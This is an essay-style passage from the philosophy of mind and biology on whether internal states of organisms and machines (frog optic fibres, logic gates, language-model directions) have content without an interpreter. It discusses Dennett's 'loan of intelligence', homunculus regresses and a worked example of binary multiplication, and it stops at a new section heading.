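# Signals, messages and commands inside organisms and machines: does content need an interpreter?

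## What it means to call an internal state a signal

Scientists often describe the insides of organisms and machines in terms borrowed from human communication. They say that neurons send signals, genes carry messages, processors obey commands, and the layers of an artificial neural network represent an image or a sentence. Philosophers of mind and of biology ask whether such descriptions are literally true. They call the property at issue intentionality, which means being about something, as a sentence can be about Paris, and has no special connection to intentions. A signal between people has a reader, but there is no obvious reader inside a skull, a cell or a chip. In 1971 the American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that anyone who calls an internal event a signal takes out a "loan of intelligence", because they assume a reader whose ability to read still needs an explanation. Philosophers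 disagree about whether an internal state can be about something in its own right, or only for someone who interprets it.

Certain fibres in a frog's optic nerve fire rapidly when a small dark object enters their part of the visual field and moves around. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) wrote in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* that they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

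A wire in a logic gate, the basic switching circuit of a computer, is at either a high or a low voltage. Engineers usually read the high voltage as "true" and the low one as "false", but they could have agreed on the opposite.

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers. Researchers sometimes find that these numbers shift in a particular direction whenever the text is, for example, in French. They may then report that the direction represents French.

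What makes any of these states about anything? The voltage seems easy to explain, because engineers agreed on a code, and without that agreement it would be only a voltage. The frog's fibres had no agreed code. They were firing at insects long before anyone put an electrode near them, so either something in the frog or its history makes them about insects, or they were about nothing until the 1950s. The direction in the language model is harder to classify. Engineers built the model but did not choose the direction, which training produced and a researcher later labelled.

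### Content and vehicle

An internal state is any event, condition or structure inside an organism or machine, described without assuming that it means anything. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, uses the term for whatever researchers measure inside a system, whether or not it turns out to represent something.

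The content of a state is what it means or stands for. Because of its content, a state can be right or wrong or, if it is a command, can be obeyed or disobeyed. The vehicle is the physical state that carries the content, as ink carries a word. One can describe a vehicle completely, in spikes per second or volts, without mentioning any content. The same vehicle can also have different contents. For example, the letters "gift" mean a present in English and poison in German. Engineers use "signal" for any varying quantity they can measure, and nobody disputes that there are neural signals in that sense. The dispute is over whether the varying quantity is a vehicle with content.

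The most important part of the definition is "right or wrong". A state misrepresents when its content does not fit the facts, as when a fuel gauge sticks at "full" while the tank is empty. Philosophers treat the possibility of misrepresentation as a test for content because, if a state could never be wrong, there would be no difference between what it represents and whatever happens to cause it.

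The fuel gauge passes the test easily, but only because people made it and read it. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, meaning content that a thing gets from its users or designers. An encyclopaedia is a stock example. Original intentionality is content that a thing has in its own right. The usual candidate is a person's belief that it is raining, which seems to be about the rain without anyone else having to read it. Dennett denies that anything has original intentionality, human minds included. His opponents answer that derived content must ultimately come from something with original content. The frog's fibre is a difficult case for both sides because it is neither a person's belief nor something made to be read.

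### Why correlation is not enough

Smoke means fire, and in one sense it did so before anyone was there to notice. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguished this sense of "mean" from the one that applies to language. If we say that a patient's spots meant measles, we can't add that the patient didn't have measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but we can add that it isn't full and the conductor made a mistake. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second, which alone allows for error, nonnatural.

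Natural information is the statistical relative of natural meaning: a dependence between a state and something else. The usual measure comes from the mathematical theory of communication and goes by the name of mutual information:

$$I(X;R)=\sum_{x,r} p(x,r)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,r)}{p(x)\,p(r)}$$

Here $X$ is some condition in the world, $R$ is the internal state, and $p(x,r)$ is the probability that they take the values $x$ and $r$ together. If the two are independent, the fraction is 1 for every pair of values, so its logarithm is 0 and the state carries no information about that condition. The more one of them narrows down the other, the larger the sum, which is measured in bits.

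That quantity is an average over many occasions. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, asks what one particular event indicates, and he sets a stricter standard. A signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability of its being so is 1 given the signal and would be less than 1 without it. Both probabilities take the receiver's background knowledge into account. Dretske requires a probability of 1 because a lower threshold would let information get lost along a chain. If 91 per cent were enough, C could make B 91 per cent probable and B could make A 91 per cent probable, while C left A below 90 per cent. C would then not carry the information about A, even though each step met the standard. The dependence must also rest on a law and not on a coincidence. When these conditions are met, Dretske holds, the signal carries the information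 whether or not anybody can extract it. He also holds that information is always true, so false information is not a kind of information.

That last feature is a serious defect for a theory of content, as the frog shows. In an invented example, a fly crosses the fibre's patch of the visual field in 100 of 1,000 moments, a drifting seed crosses it in another 20, and the fibre fires on exactly those 120 occasions. Its firing carries about 0.39 bits of information about whether there is a fly, and about 0.53 bits about whether there is a small dark moving thing. When the fibre fires at a seed, the firing is an error if its content is "fly", but not if its content is "small dark moving thing". On the second reading, the firing is never an error. The statistics favour that reading, if they favour either. On Dretske's strict standard, the firing does not carry the information that a fly is there,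 because flies account for only 83 per cent of the firings. It carries the information that a fly or a seed is there, which is true every time. Real fibres also respond to things other than flies. Lettvin and colleagues got excellent responses from fly-sized objects that they moved about with a magnet.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem. Anything that sets off a state by mistake can be added to the state's content with an "or", so that it no longer counts as a mistake. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate the problem with a brain state that dogs usually cause and that a horse causes in poor light. The obvious fix is to define the content as whatever causes the state in good conditions, but a table of probabilities does not specify which conditions are good. Somebody has to supply that standard from outside, and theories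 of content disagree mostly about where it comes from.

Landau and Keren raise the problem because machine-learning researchers use "representation" for any internal encoding of data that a model can work with. That usage is harmless for engineering, but it causes trouble when someone finds that the activity of two models has a similar structure and concludes that both represent the same reality. Similar structure is not enough to establish what either model's states are about.

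Correlation also gives a state too many contents. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. If correlation were enough for representation, such a cell would represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, all at once. A person's heart rate would represent excitement. And the formula above gives the same value if $X$ and $R$ are swapped, so the fly would represent the fibre as much as the fibre represents the fly.

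Perhaps their best case is a person who puts on prism glasses that swap left and right. At first this person reaches to the left for things that are on the right, and it is natural to say that the visual system misrepresents where those things are. Yet the glasses destroy no information, because the visual states depend on the positions of objects as reliably as before, only by a different rule. The mistake shows up in what the rest of the person does with those states, which suggests that content has something to do with how a state is used, and so with whoever or whatever uses it.

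### Three things that people call an interpreter

The phrase "whoever or whatever" leaves a lot unclear, because people use "interpreter" for three different things, and each has a place in the frog example.

An outside observer can assign a meaning to an internal state. Lettvin and colleagues could see both the object in front of the frog and the spikes on their screen, and they matched the two. They compared the task to working out the code of a man who reports on the clouds, which is not hard if you can see his part of the sky. Such an observer understands something, but the frog did not need one to catch prey.

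An inner reader would be something inside the frog that receives the spikes and understands that a bug is nearby. Anatomists have found nothing like this. Philosophers call such a reader a homunculus, an inner part credited with the ability that the theory is meant to explain.

A mechanism may also simply respond, without having to understand anything. In the frog, the optic fibres end in the tectum, the main visual centre of the brain, and activity there helps to cause the snap at the prey. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls a mechanism that responds in this way a consumer. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter by the philosopher David Papineau, illustrates the term with monkeys that run into the trees when they hear a leopard alarm. In its account, the monkey that calls is the producer, and the behaviour of the consumers, the monkeys that respond, determines what the call means. A consumer can be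 a whole monkey, a patch of tissue or a circuit.

These are easy to confuse. Lettvin and colleagues showed that cells in the retina respond selectively to edges, curvature, movement and dimming, and that the brain receives the results. They concluded that the eye speaks to the brain in a language "already highly organized and interpreted". The interpretation here consists of mechanisms responding selectively, but the word "language" can suggest that someone is listening.

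The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished a sign's interpreter from its interpretant. In his best-known definition, which *A Perfusion of Signs* quotes, a sign stands to somebody (the interpreter) for something and creates in that person's mind a further sign (the interpretant). Of the two, Peirce thought the interpretant was essential. *Sign Relations • Comment 10* (2018) brings together two passages on this point. In 1866 he argued that a word, strictly speaking, stands to an equivalent image in the memory and not to a person. In 1908 he called the words "upon a person" in his own definition "a sop to Cerberus", added because he despaired of getting the broader idea across. Replacing the interpreter with an interpretant does not by itself remove the need for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* explains that each interpretant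 in his early theory is itself a sign and so needs an interpretant of its own, without end.

### Three claims that cannot all stand

With these terms the trouble behind Dennett's charge comes down to three claims, each of them plausible taken alone.

1. Internal states have content.
2. Content requires an interpreter who understands.
3. Understanding is to be explained by internal states that have content.

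Suppose that Ann understands the sentence "the kettle is boiling" because certain states in her brain carry the right content. Those states then need an interpreter who understands them. If the interpreter is Ann, her understanding explains itself. If it is a part of Ann, that part needs contentful states of its own, and a further interpreter for those. If it is a neuroscientist with a scanner, Ann understood nothing until the neuroscientist arrived, and the neuroscientist has a brain too. (Strictly, the claims clash only if explanations may not run in a circle or go on for ever. Most people grant that. Peirce, who was untroubled by endless chains of signs, is a partial exception.)

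Some critics reject the claim that internal states have content. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker hold that only a whole creature reads, knows or gives orders, so a "message" in a nerve is at best a figure of speech. They can accept every measurement from the frog's optic nerve as a finding about causes and correlations, but they need to explain why the figure of speech has been so useful in the laboratory.

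Dretske, Millikan and Papineau hold that an internal state can have content without an interpreter who understands it. *The Trouble of Misrepresantation in Dretske's Information-Theoretic Account* (Gökel 2018) bluntly states the view they oppose, that no information flows between two events without intelligent life to observe and interpret them. Dretske objected to this view that starting from interpreters "assumes what is to be explained", namely why some physical systems can interpret and others cannot. He starts from natural information instead, and then has to explain how error is possible. He proposes that during learning a structure acquires the job of carrying a certain piece of information, and that a later instance which fails at the job is a false belief. Millikan and Papineau look for the job in what consumers do with a state and in the evolutionary history behind it. All three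 accounts depend on whether jobs and functions can supply a standard of right and wrong without bringing an interpreter back in.

Dennett keeps the requirement for an interpreter but loosens it. He allows understanding to come in degrees, so a clever interpreter can be made up of less clever ones, which are made up of mere mechanisms. He also bases the attribution of content on how successfully we can treat a system as a rational agent.

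The philosopher John Searle rejects the claim that contentful internal states explain understanding. In his view, the brain causes conscious understanding through its biology, somewhat as the stomach causes digestion, and the ones and zeros in a logic gate exist only for the people who use the machine. His view avoids both the circle and the regress, but it leaves future biologists to discover how the brain causes understanding.

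## Dennett's loan of intelligence

The image of the loan comes from Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), a paper about how people explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. Dennett's first example is a chess computer. He observed that the best way to guess its next move is often to ask what a rational player with the same information would do. He used the term "Intentional system" for anything whose behaviour people can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. This method requires no knowledge of what goes on inside the machine, so it can't explain how the machine manages to be rational. A psychologist who wants to know how people manage to be rational has to look inside them and describe the parts.

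Dennett wrote that anyone who calls an event or structure in a brain "a signal or message or command" thereby "takes out a loan of intelligence". The description assumes a reader for the signal or a commander for the command, since otherwise the signals would "decay unreceived, uncomprehended". The theorist has to repay the loan by finding these readers and analysing them away. Until then, the theory contains little people who are clever enough to read signals, with no explanation of how they do it.

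The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who calls an internal event a signal assumes that something in the system reads it.
2. Reading a signal takes intelligence.
3. A theory of intelligence must not leave any intelligence unexplained.
4. So a theory of intelligence that calls internal events signals is incomplete until it explains how the readers do their work.

*Brainstorms* (Dennett, 1981), a collection of essays, contains a conspicuous example of a loan of intelligence. The psychologist B. F. Skinner saw a television cartoon about what happens when someone pricks a finger. Impulses run up the nerves to a screen in the brain, where a little man wakes up, sees the screen flash and pulls a lever to move the finger away. Skinner remarked that explaining the little man's behaviour would presumably require another film.

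Most loans are harder to spot. Suppose you ask the designer of a chess program how it "figured out" that it should move its knight, and he replies that it recognised that its opponent couldn't counterattack without losing a rook. He has told you that the program recognises things without explaining how anyone could build a machine that does, which is what you wanted to know. The loan is easy to miss because he hasn't mentioned a little man or any mysterious process, and he may know exactly what happens in every circuit.

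For Dennett, a loan of intelligence must be repaid only if the theory is supposed to explain intelligence. Economists and game theorists also assume that people are rational, but Dennett does not object, because they are not trying to explain rationality.

### Why borrowing is allowed

Dennett accepts loans of intelligence but objects to theorists who never repay them. Three pages after this passage, he recommends taking out such loans as the "most promising tactic" for discovering how a creature works inside. Read by itself, the passage can sound like a ban on talk of neural signals, because it ends with the warning that wherever a theory relies on intentional language, "there a little man is concealed".

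Dennett's tactic is to assign content to internal events first and then look for mechanisms that would make sense of it. For example, some fibres in the frog's optic nerve fire at small dark moving objects. An anatomist who provisionally reads the firing as "bug here" has a reason to look for a mechanism further along that turns it into a well-aimed snap. Without the label, the firing is one electrical event among thousands. If the mechanism exists, the label has helped the anatomist find it, but if the fibres turn out to control only the frog's breathing, the label was probably wrong.

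Dennett thought researchers in artificial intelligence already worked like this. They began with a problem, such as how to get a computer to consider the right information, and ended with a design that solved it. He thought neurophysiologists also borrowed intelligence when they spoke of information passing through the nervous system, although many preferred to ignore the debt.

Dennett's example of a successful loan is genetics. For years geneticists used "gene" for whatever transmitted a heritable trait, without knowing its chemistry. Dennett considers this respectable science as long as nobody took the word for a full explanation. A psychologist can talk about a "belief store" on the same terms, by specifying what it must do and leaving its mechanism to be explained later.

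### The dispute with Quine and Skinner

Skinner and the philosopher W. V. Quine, for different reasons, wanted to ban intentional language from psychology at every level. Dennett compared them to New England conservatives who disapprove of all deficit spending.

Quine feared that nobody could repay the loans. He accepted an argument that nobody can translate talk of beliefs and desires into sentences without such words, and concluded that science should do without such talk. Dennett agrees that the translation is impossible, but he doesn't think repayment requires it. Every clock is a physical object, but nobody could define "clock" in the language of physics and chemistry in a way that includes both sundials and digital watches and excludes everything that isn't a clock. Dennett proposes to "legitimize" talk of beliefs by supplying rules for ascribing them and showing that the ascriptions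 predict behaviour.

In *Reductionism ad absurdum*, Nizami (2017) raises a more recent version of the worry about repayment, one that does not involve translation. Nizami argues that neuroscientists' talk of signals implies a homunculus who examines the incoming spikes. This homunculus would need a brain with another homunculus in it, and Nizami maintains that Dennett has not stopped the regress.

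Skinner thought that what the theorist borrows is worthless in the first place. Molière has a doctor who explains that opium puts people to sleep because of its sleep-producing power, and Skinner suspected that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires were equally empty, because one can always invent a belief to fit what somebody did. (His writings give several reasons for distrusting such explanations, not all consistent. Dennett admits to putting a few words in his mouth.)

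Dennett concedes part of this. He would bet good money that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. This prediction is testable, but it would hold equally well for any Martians with whom we could converse, because it assumes only that they are competent and want to get the answer right. Its success therefore doesn't confirm any particular account of how a mathematician's brain multiplies. Borrowing intelligence has some value for the theorist because it yields predictions, but it doesn't explain intelligence.

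Skinner hoped to do better with laws that connect stimuli to responses and mention no beliefs. Dennett replied that these laws seemed to work only because of how Skinner set up his experiments. In a Skinner box, a cage where a rat learns to press a bar for food, the rat has almost nothing else sensible to do.

To show this, he imagines strapping a mathematician into such a box with only his head free to move. The mathematician sees a card with the problem seven times five and can reach two buttons, marked "35" and "34". After a few electric shocks to his feet, he hears "Answer now!" He will probably push "35" with his forehead, even if nobody has trained him to. We can state that prediction purely in terms of sounds and head movements, but nobody would think to make it without assuming that he understands the problem and wants the shocks to stop.

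Dennett's next example is a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose. If the law connects the stimulus to those bodily movements, then the mouse should still take four steps and jab at the air when the bar is moved an inch further away. Dennett expects it to take a fifth step instead.

A follower of Skinner could say that the mouse has learned to get the bar down by whatever movements it takes. Dennett answers with the example of a man who has been trained to press the button under the longer of two pictures and is then shown the Müller-Lyer illusion. Its two lines are equal but look unequal, because the fins at the ends of one spread outwards and those on the other fold back. If training had attached the man's response to actual length, the illusion should not affect him, but Dennett predicts that he will choose the line that seems longer.

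These are thought experiments, and real animals do not always adjust. In 1907 the psychologists John Watson and Harvey Carr trained rats to run along an alley to food and then shortened the alley, and the rats ran straight into the end wall. That is much closer to jabbing at the air than to taking a sensible fifth step. Dennett can allow for such cases because he accepts that finding a simple mechanism sometimes shows that we credited an animal with too much intelligence. His example in *Brainstorms* is a wasp that leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she goes in to inspect it. Each time an experimenter moved the cricket a few inches away, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, forty times in all. So the moved bar is an argument against Skinner only when the animal does adjust.

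Researchers have since tested the illusion on animals. Keep, Zulch and Wilkinson (2018), in *Truth is in the eye of the beholder*, trained four pet dogs to touch the longer of two lines on a screen and three to touch the shorter. Control trials, including some with figures of equal overall length, showed that the dogs were judging Müller-Lyer figures by overall size. Because outward fins make the whole figure bigger, the dogs had chosen as if they saw the illusion. Most studies of other species report that the animals are susceptible. Watanabe, Nakamura and Fujita (2019), in *Perception of the Müller-Lyer Illusion in Budgerigars and Pigeons*, found that their birds erred in the same direction as people, and that the overall length of the figures could not explain the error.

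The birds behave as Dennett would expect, but the dogs are awkward for both sides. Someone who expected the dogs to choose the line that looked longer to them would have predicted their choices correctly, but for the wrong reason. A behaviourist could explain those choices by the size of the figure, a physical feature, without mentioning how anything seemed to a dog.

Dennett has a better argument for cases in which the behaviourist can't name such a feature. A man who has never been robbed hands over his wallet at gunpoint. Skinner has to say that something similar enough in the man's past trained him to do this, but he can't specify the similarity in terms of stimuli and movements. Past threats may mostly have taught the man to apologise. Dennett suggests that the histories that would produce this behaviour are alike in having taught the man a certain fact. If so, Skinner has borrowed intelligence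 too, only in a more cumbersome vocabulary. The philosopher Ullin Place defended Skinner, and Dennett (1987) replied in *Skinner Placed*. Place came to think that they largely agreed about what was wrong with Skinner's reasons, but he still held that Skinner's way of analysing behaviour could survive without those reasons.

### Does every signal need an intelligent reader?

Dennett argues that signals need a reader because they would otherwise go "unreceived, uncomprehended", but a signal can be received without being comprehended. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the boiler. The switch responds to the strip without understanding anything. A signal needs a consumer, meaning a mechanism that responds to it, to have its effect. Whether the consumer must also be intelligent depends on what the theorist expects it to do.

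Suppose a theorist claims that one region of a poker player's brain informs another that an opponent is bluffing. The receiving region then has to do what a poker player would do with this news, such as raising the bet now and remembering the bluff next week, so the theorist has taken out a large loan of intelligence. A theorist who says that a signal tells a boiler the room is cold takes out a tiny loan, if any. Dennett's wording allows for loans of different sizes, since he credits the readers only with "enough intelligence to read the signals".

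Dennett does insist that the chess computer must do more than store information. A sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English possesses its information only in a weak sense. The computer must possess information in a stronger sense, because its opponent expects it to use that information. But this requirement applies to the whole machine, and it doesn't follow that any single circuit must understand what reaches it, just as a bank can know your address although none of its filing cabinets does. The first two premises are therefore true of some signals and false of others.

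The premise that a theory of intelligence must leave no intelligence unexplained is hard to deny if it concerns the ability and not each use of it. "It saw that it could win a rook" may be a good explanation of one chess move. Dennett (1974) praises Darwin for explaining apparent purposes by a principle that is "utterly independent of 'meaning' or 'purpose'", and a finished psychology would have to do the same for intelligence. Psychologists can divide this work, so someone who studies memory can assume that people recognise faces and leave it to a colleague to explain how.

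### Can grammar reveal a hidden reader?

Dennett wanted a purely formal way to find where a theory relies on a loan of intelligence. His test, which he admitted looked slapdash, was mainly about substitution. Oedipus married Jocasta, and Jocasta was his mother, so he married his mother. But Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, and it does not follow that he wanted to marry his mother. After "wanted", we can't safely swap two names for the same person. Dennett counts an expression as Intentional if it blocks substitution in this way, or if its object need not exist, as when someone looks for the fountain of youth.

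The test sometimes gives a false positive. Eight is necessarily greater than seven, and eight is the number of planets, but the number of planets is not necessarily greater than seven. This substitution fails even though the arithmetic involves no little man. Natural information also produces a false positive, at least on Dretske's account, which requires a signal's dependence on what it indicates to rest on a law. A metal detector's beep can carry the information that there is metal in the sand. If all the metal on that beach happens to be coins that one family dropped, the beep still doesn't carry the information that the family's coins are there.

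The test also misses some cases. "The nerve sends a signal to the calf muscle" remains true if we replace "the calf muscle" with "the muscle that the surgeon photographed". The test can therefore pass the words "signal", "message" and "command" as harmless until somebody specifies the signal's content, for instance that there is a fly. Dennett's example of the mathematician is a more serious counterexample. The prediction about shocks, sounds and head movements contains no intentional words, and Dennett introduced it to show that such a prediction can depend on a hidden assumption of rationality. So the test is better at finding places where a theorist has specified a content than at finding hidden readers.

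### Competence and content

Dennett asks for mechanisms that "function appropriately" with the messages, which suggests that the loan is repaid once we can describe everything the reader does without assuming that it understands anything. He thinks we can still talk about messages after that. Explaining how a computer plays chess doesn't show that it isn't really playing chess, just as explaining colour by colourless atoms doesn't show that the American flag isn't red, white and blue. Dennett thinks the wasp is different because the explanation of her behaviour is so simple. But he doesn't say how complicated a mechanism has to be before it vindicates our description of an animal instead of debunking it.

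Another difficulty is that the metaphor of a single loan covers two things that need explaining. We have to explain how the reader manages to respond as it does (the debt of competence) and why the signal means one thing and not another (the debt of content).

Suppose anatomists trace every connection from the frog's eye to its tongue and can predict each snap from the behaviour of single cells. They have then explained the frog's competence without relying on a reader's unexplained intelligence. But their wiring diagram is the same whether the signal is about flies or about small dark moving things, so they can't tell from it whether a snap at a drifting seed is a mistake.

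We can also establish a message's content without explaining how its receiver is able to understand it. A spy may learn from a stolen codebook that "the heron has landed" means the attack begins at dawn, but still have no idea how the receiving officer's brain gets from the words to the meaning.

The dogs show why experiments on behaviour can only partly settle what an animal is responding to. At first their choices fitted both "longer line" and "bigger figure", and the control trials decided between the two. Further trials might separate "bigger figure" from "figure with more black in it". But if two descriptions apply to the same figures in every possible trial, the dogs' choices can't be evidence for one over the other.

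In 1971 Dennett didn't expect mechanisms to settle content. He imagines a theory of someone's neurology that predicts every sentence the person would assent to. He argues that whether the theory has uncovered the person's beliefs or only "assent-inducers" depends on how consistent, reasonable and true the sentences are together. A piece of neural tissue has a particular belief as its content only if we have already granted that the whole system is rational enough to have beliefs.

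So the theorist assumes rationality to label the brain's states, but is also supposed to explain rationality. This need not be a vicious circle, because explaining how a frog comes to behave sensibly is a different task from justifying the label "bug here". Stich (1981), in *Dennett on intentional systems*, still doubted that Dennett's "intentional coin" could explain as much as he hoped. Even if it could, the anatomists with their complete wiring diagram would have to judge the frog as a whole before they could say what its signals were about.

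## Homunculi and the attempt to replace them with simpler mechanisms

A theorist who wants to explain the competence attributed to an inner reader has to say what the reader does without relying on intelligence that still needs explaining. A theory can mention inner agents without starting a regress, but some theories are open to the objection, which critics often make, that any inner reader would need a reader of its own, and so on forever.

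The philosopher Keil, in *Homunkulismus in den Kognitionswissenschaften*, sets a simple test. If a theory claims to explain an ability, it must not merely find a part of the system that has the same ability. His best example is the image on the retina, which is upside down. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler wondered why we nevertheless see things the right way up, and he first guessed that a second lens in the eye turned the image back. But the image needs turning only if somebody inside is looking at it, and that somebody would have to be able to see. (Anthony Kenny's term "homunculus fallacy" covers more than this, namely any careless use of words for human beings about things that are not enough like them.)

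The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a regress argument against a theory that doesn't mention a homunculus. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he attacked the idea that acting intelligently always means first consulting a rule and then applying it. On this view, a good cook has to go over the recipe in his head before he cooks. But people can also think about recipes intelligently or stupidly, for instance by choosing one that calls for an oven they don't have. If every intelligent act requires an earlier intelligent act of thinking, the cook must first think about which recipe to think about, and so on without end, so he never starts cooking. Ryle's argument refutes the claim that all intelligent action works this way, but some skills could still depend on inner instructions, as long as the process eventually reaches a step that needs none.

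Jerry Fodor took up that possibility in "The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation" (1968). He imagined a little man in the head who keeps a library. When you want to tie your shoes, the little man takes down the volume on shoe-tying and reads the instruction to take the left end of the lace in the left hand. He presses a button with that label, and cogs and levers move your hand. He continues until he reaches the word "end", then puts the book back.

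The little man in Fodor's story can only read and press buttons. He can't tie shoes, so there is no regress of shoe-tying. But the story doesn't explain how he reads, which is harder to explain than tying a bow. Fodor therefore thought that psychologists should break the instructions down into operations so elementary that the nervous system performs them without consulting anything, and replace the little man with others who can each do less.

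The psychologist Fred Attneave had already defended inner agents in "In Defense of Homunculi" (1961). As Nizami quotes him, we get a regress only if we "make the homunculus do everything". Attneave allowed for homunculi inside homunculi, provided each has some function that the next one in lacks. Suppose the outermost can see, remember and decide, the next can remember and decide, and the innermost can only decide. Each has fewer abilities than the one outside it, so there can't be more than three. But the innermost homunculus may not be simple, because deciding may be the hardest of the three abilities to explain.

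### Making the parts more stupid

Dennett's method adds the missing requirement that the little man's replacements be less clever than he is. In 1969 Dennett had scorned theories that replace the little man with a committee. In *Brainstorms* he calls that scorn "a big mistake", because a committee of less clever members is how a theorist can explain the intelligence that the little man was assumed to have.

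His model is the way programmers work. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English divides the task into smaller ones, such as recognising that a sentence is a question and telling its subject from its predicate. The programmer assigns each task to an imaginary specialist, then divides that specialist's job in the same way. Eventually the jobs become simple enough for a machine to do, such as picking the larger of two numbers.

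Dennett connects this stopping point with Church's thesis, the widely accepted but unprovable claim that a very simple abstract computer can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following rules without insight. He argues that a psychological theory still contains homunculi if its smallest parts have to do tasks that are too hard for such a computer.

### Six times eight

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle illustrates the method with a machine that multiplies six by eight, although he thinks the method fails. He moves quickly from multiplication to addition to binary digits. With the steps filled in, the machine could work like this.

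The machine takes in 6 and 8 and outputs 48, so it must be able to multiply. It contains an adder and a counter. The adder starts with 6 and adds another 6 seven times, which gives 12, 18, 24, 30, 36, 42 and 48. The counter starts at seven, goes down by one after each addition, and stops the adder at zero. Neither part can multiply, but one must be able to add and the other must be able to count down and stop.

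The adder can't handle decimal numbers either. A converter first matches the digit 6 to the binary number 110, which stands for one four, one two and no ones. The converter needs no arithmetic, because it only has to connect each of ten keys to the right pattern of 0s and 1s. The adder then goes through the columns from right to left, as children do at school. The first addition is

$$110+110=1100$$

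In the right-hand column, 0 and 0 make 0. In the middle, 1 and 1 make 0, with 1 to carry. On the left, 1 and 1 and the carried 1 make 1, with another 1 to carry, which becomes the first digit of the answer. The result, 1100, is twelve. After the seventh addition the adder has reached 110000, which is thirty-two plus sixteen, and a second converter turns this into "48" for the display.

To add a single column, the machine needs a part that takes in two digits and the carry from the previous column. The part outputs 1 as the answer's digit if an odd number of its three inputs are 1, and it carries a 1 if at least two of them are. It has to respond correctly to only eight combinations of inputs. It doesn't have to be able to add longer numbers, and it works the same way whether its column is for ones or thirty-twos.

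Engineers can build that part out of logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Two switches in series work as an AND gate, since current flows only if both are closed. Each switch only has to open and close, which can be explained without a homunculus.

So the method works for competence. We began with a machine that can multiply and ended with switches, and no part along the way had the ability it was supposed to explain. Dennett says that if a program runs successfully, we can be certain its homunculi are gone. But the program shows only one way of getting the answer. Most adults remember that six eights are forty-eight rather than adding six to itself seven times. Dennett accepts that a successful program proves only that a mechanism *could* have an ability, and that showing people do it the same way takes more work.

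### Representations that "understand themselves"

Dennett thought computers had also solved a much older puzzle, which he called Hume's problem after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Psychology seems to need internal representations, such as ideas, images or maps, but these seem to need an inner user who understands them, which leads to a circle or regress.

Hume tried to explain thinking without an inner self that inspects its ideas. In his account, each idea calls up the next through association. Dennett says this couldn't have worked, because Hume had no account of how representations could understand themselves. Dennett thinks data structures, the organised records that computer programs operate on, do understand themselves in the sense that matters.

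They can do this because the more of the work is built into a representation, the less its user has to be able to do. A pianist needs years of training to play from a printed score. A player piano needs none, because its music comes on a roll of paper with holes in it. When a hole passes over the right spot, air flows through and sets off the mechanism that strikes the matching note. But a violinist couldn't use the roll, though she could at least read the melody in the score. Dennett says that programmers face the same limitation, since simpler users can handle only specialised representations.

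He admits that no single representation fully understands itself. The record is always to some degree separate from the mechanism that uses it, just as a piano roll needs a piano. The organisation of the whole system replaces the reader who understands.

Some philosophers would refuse to call the holes, or a computer's data, representations. Dennett replies that, in that case, psychology may not need representations, because "internal pseudo-representations may do just as well". This is a good defence of his claim that the regress can end, but it also means that a machine's success doesn't show that its internal states have content. We would then need some other reason to believe that our own representations are genuine.

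### Zeros, ones and voltages

The multiplication example has the same gap. I described the switches in terms of 0s and 1s, but a switch has only a higher or lower voltage on either side of it.

Which voltage we count as 1 changes how we describe a logic circuit, but not what it physically does. A gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high is an AND gate if high means 1. If high means 0, the same gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it is an OR gate.

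The adder is more surprising because the same voltages can be read as two different calculations. Suppose four of its input wires carry the pattern low, high, high, low, the other four carry the same pattern, and its five output wires carry low, high, high, low, low. If high means 1, the inputs are 0110 and 0110 and the output is 01100, so the circuit has added six and six to get twelve. If high means 0, the inputs are 1001 and 1001 and the output is 10011, so the circuit has produced nineteen from nine and nine. On this second reading, it always outputs the sum plus one. An engineer could predict every voltage in the circuit without knowing which calculation it was supposed to do.

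If the lowest-level states already mean 0 and 1, the method assumes their content without explaining it. Searle's distinction between intrinsic and observer-relative meaning challenges this assumption. If the states are only voltages, the method avoids the assumption, but something other than subdivision has to explain how higher-level states get their content. Dennett takes the second option and holds that a physical event has content because of the role it normally plays in a well-designed system. Connecting the adder to a keypad and a display would favour one reading, but the marks on the keys stand for numbers only because people use them that way. A frog's optic nerve is connected instead to an eye and a tongue, which no user has labelled.

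Nizami argues that Attneave and Dennett don't get rid of homunculi, even in terms of competence. By his definition, every homunculus in the series must be as capable as the one that contains it, so calling a less capable part a homunculus just changes the meaning of the word. But equally capable homunculi are what Attneave and Dennett want to avoid, and a definition can't show that less capable parts are impossible. He also objects that neurons don't sit inside other neurons. They don't have to, because the adder is "inside" the multiplier only in the sense that adding is part of the multiplier's work, much as a platoon's job is part of a regiment's.

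A better objection is that picking the larger of two numbers, or saying yes or no, is still something that people do. Nizami cites the philosopher Joseph Margolis, who argued in 1980 that Dennett's stupid homunculi never get close to working without any intentionality, and McMullen, who remarked that the idea of "completely stupid knowers" contradicts itself. But a circuit doesn't have to know anything to raise its output whenever one voltage is higher than another. This description leaves out the fact that the voltages stood for numbers. Margolis is therefore right about content, but he hasn't shown that any competence is left unexplained.

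Nizami prefers to say that abilities such as interpreting and comparing emerge from the activity of enormous numbers of neurons. He also suggests that truly emergent phenomena may be incomprehensible. If so, calling understanding emergent means giving up on explaining it.

### Neurons with needs

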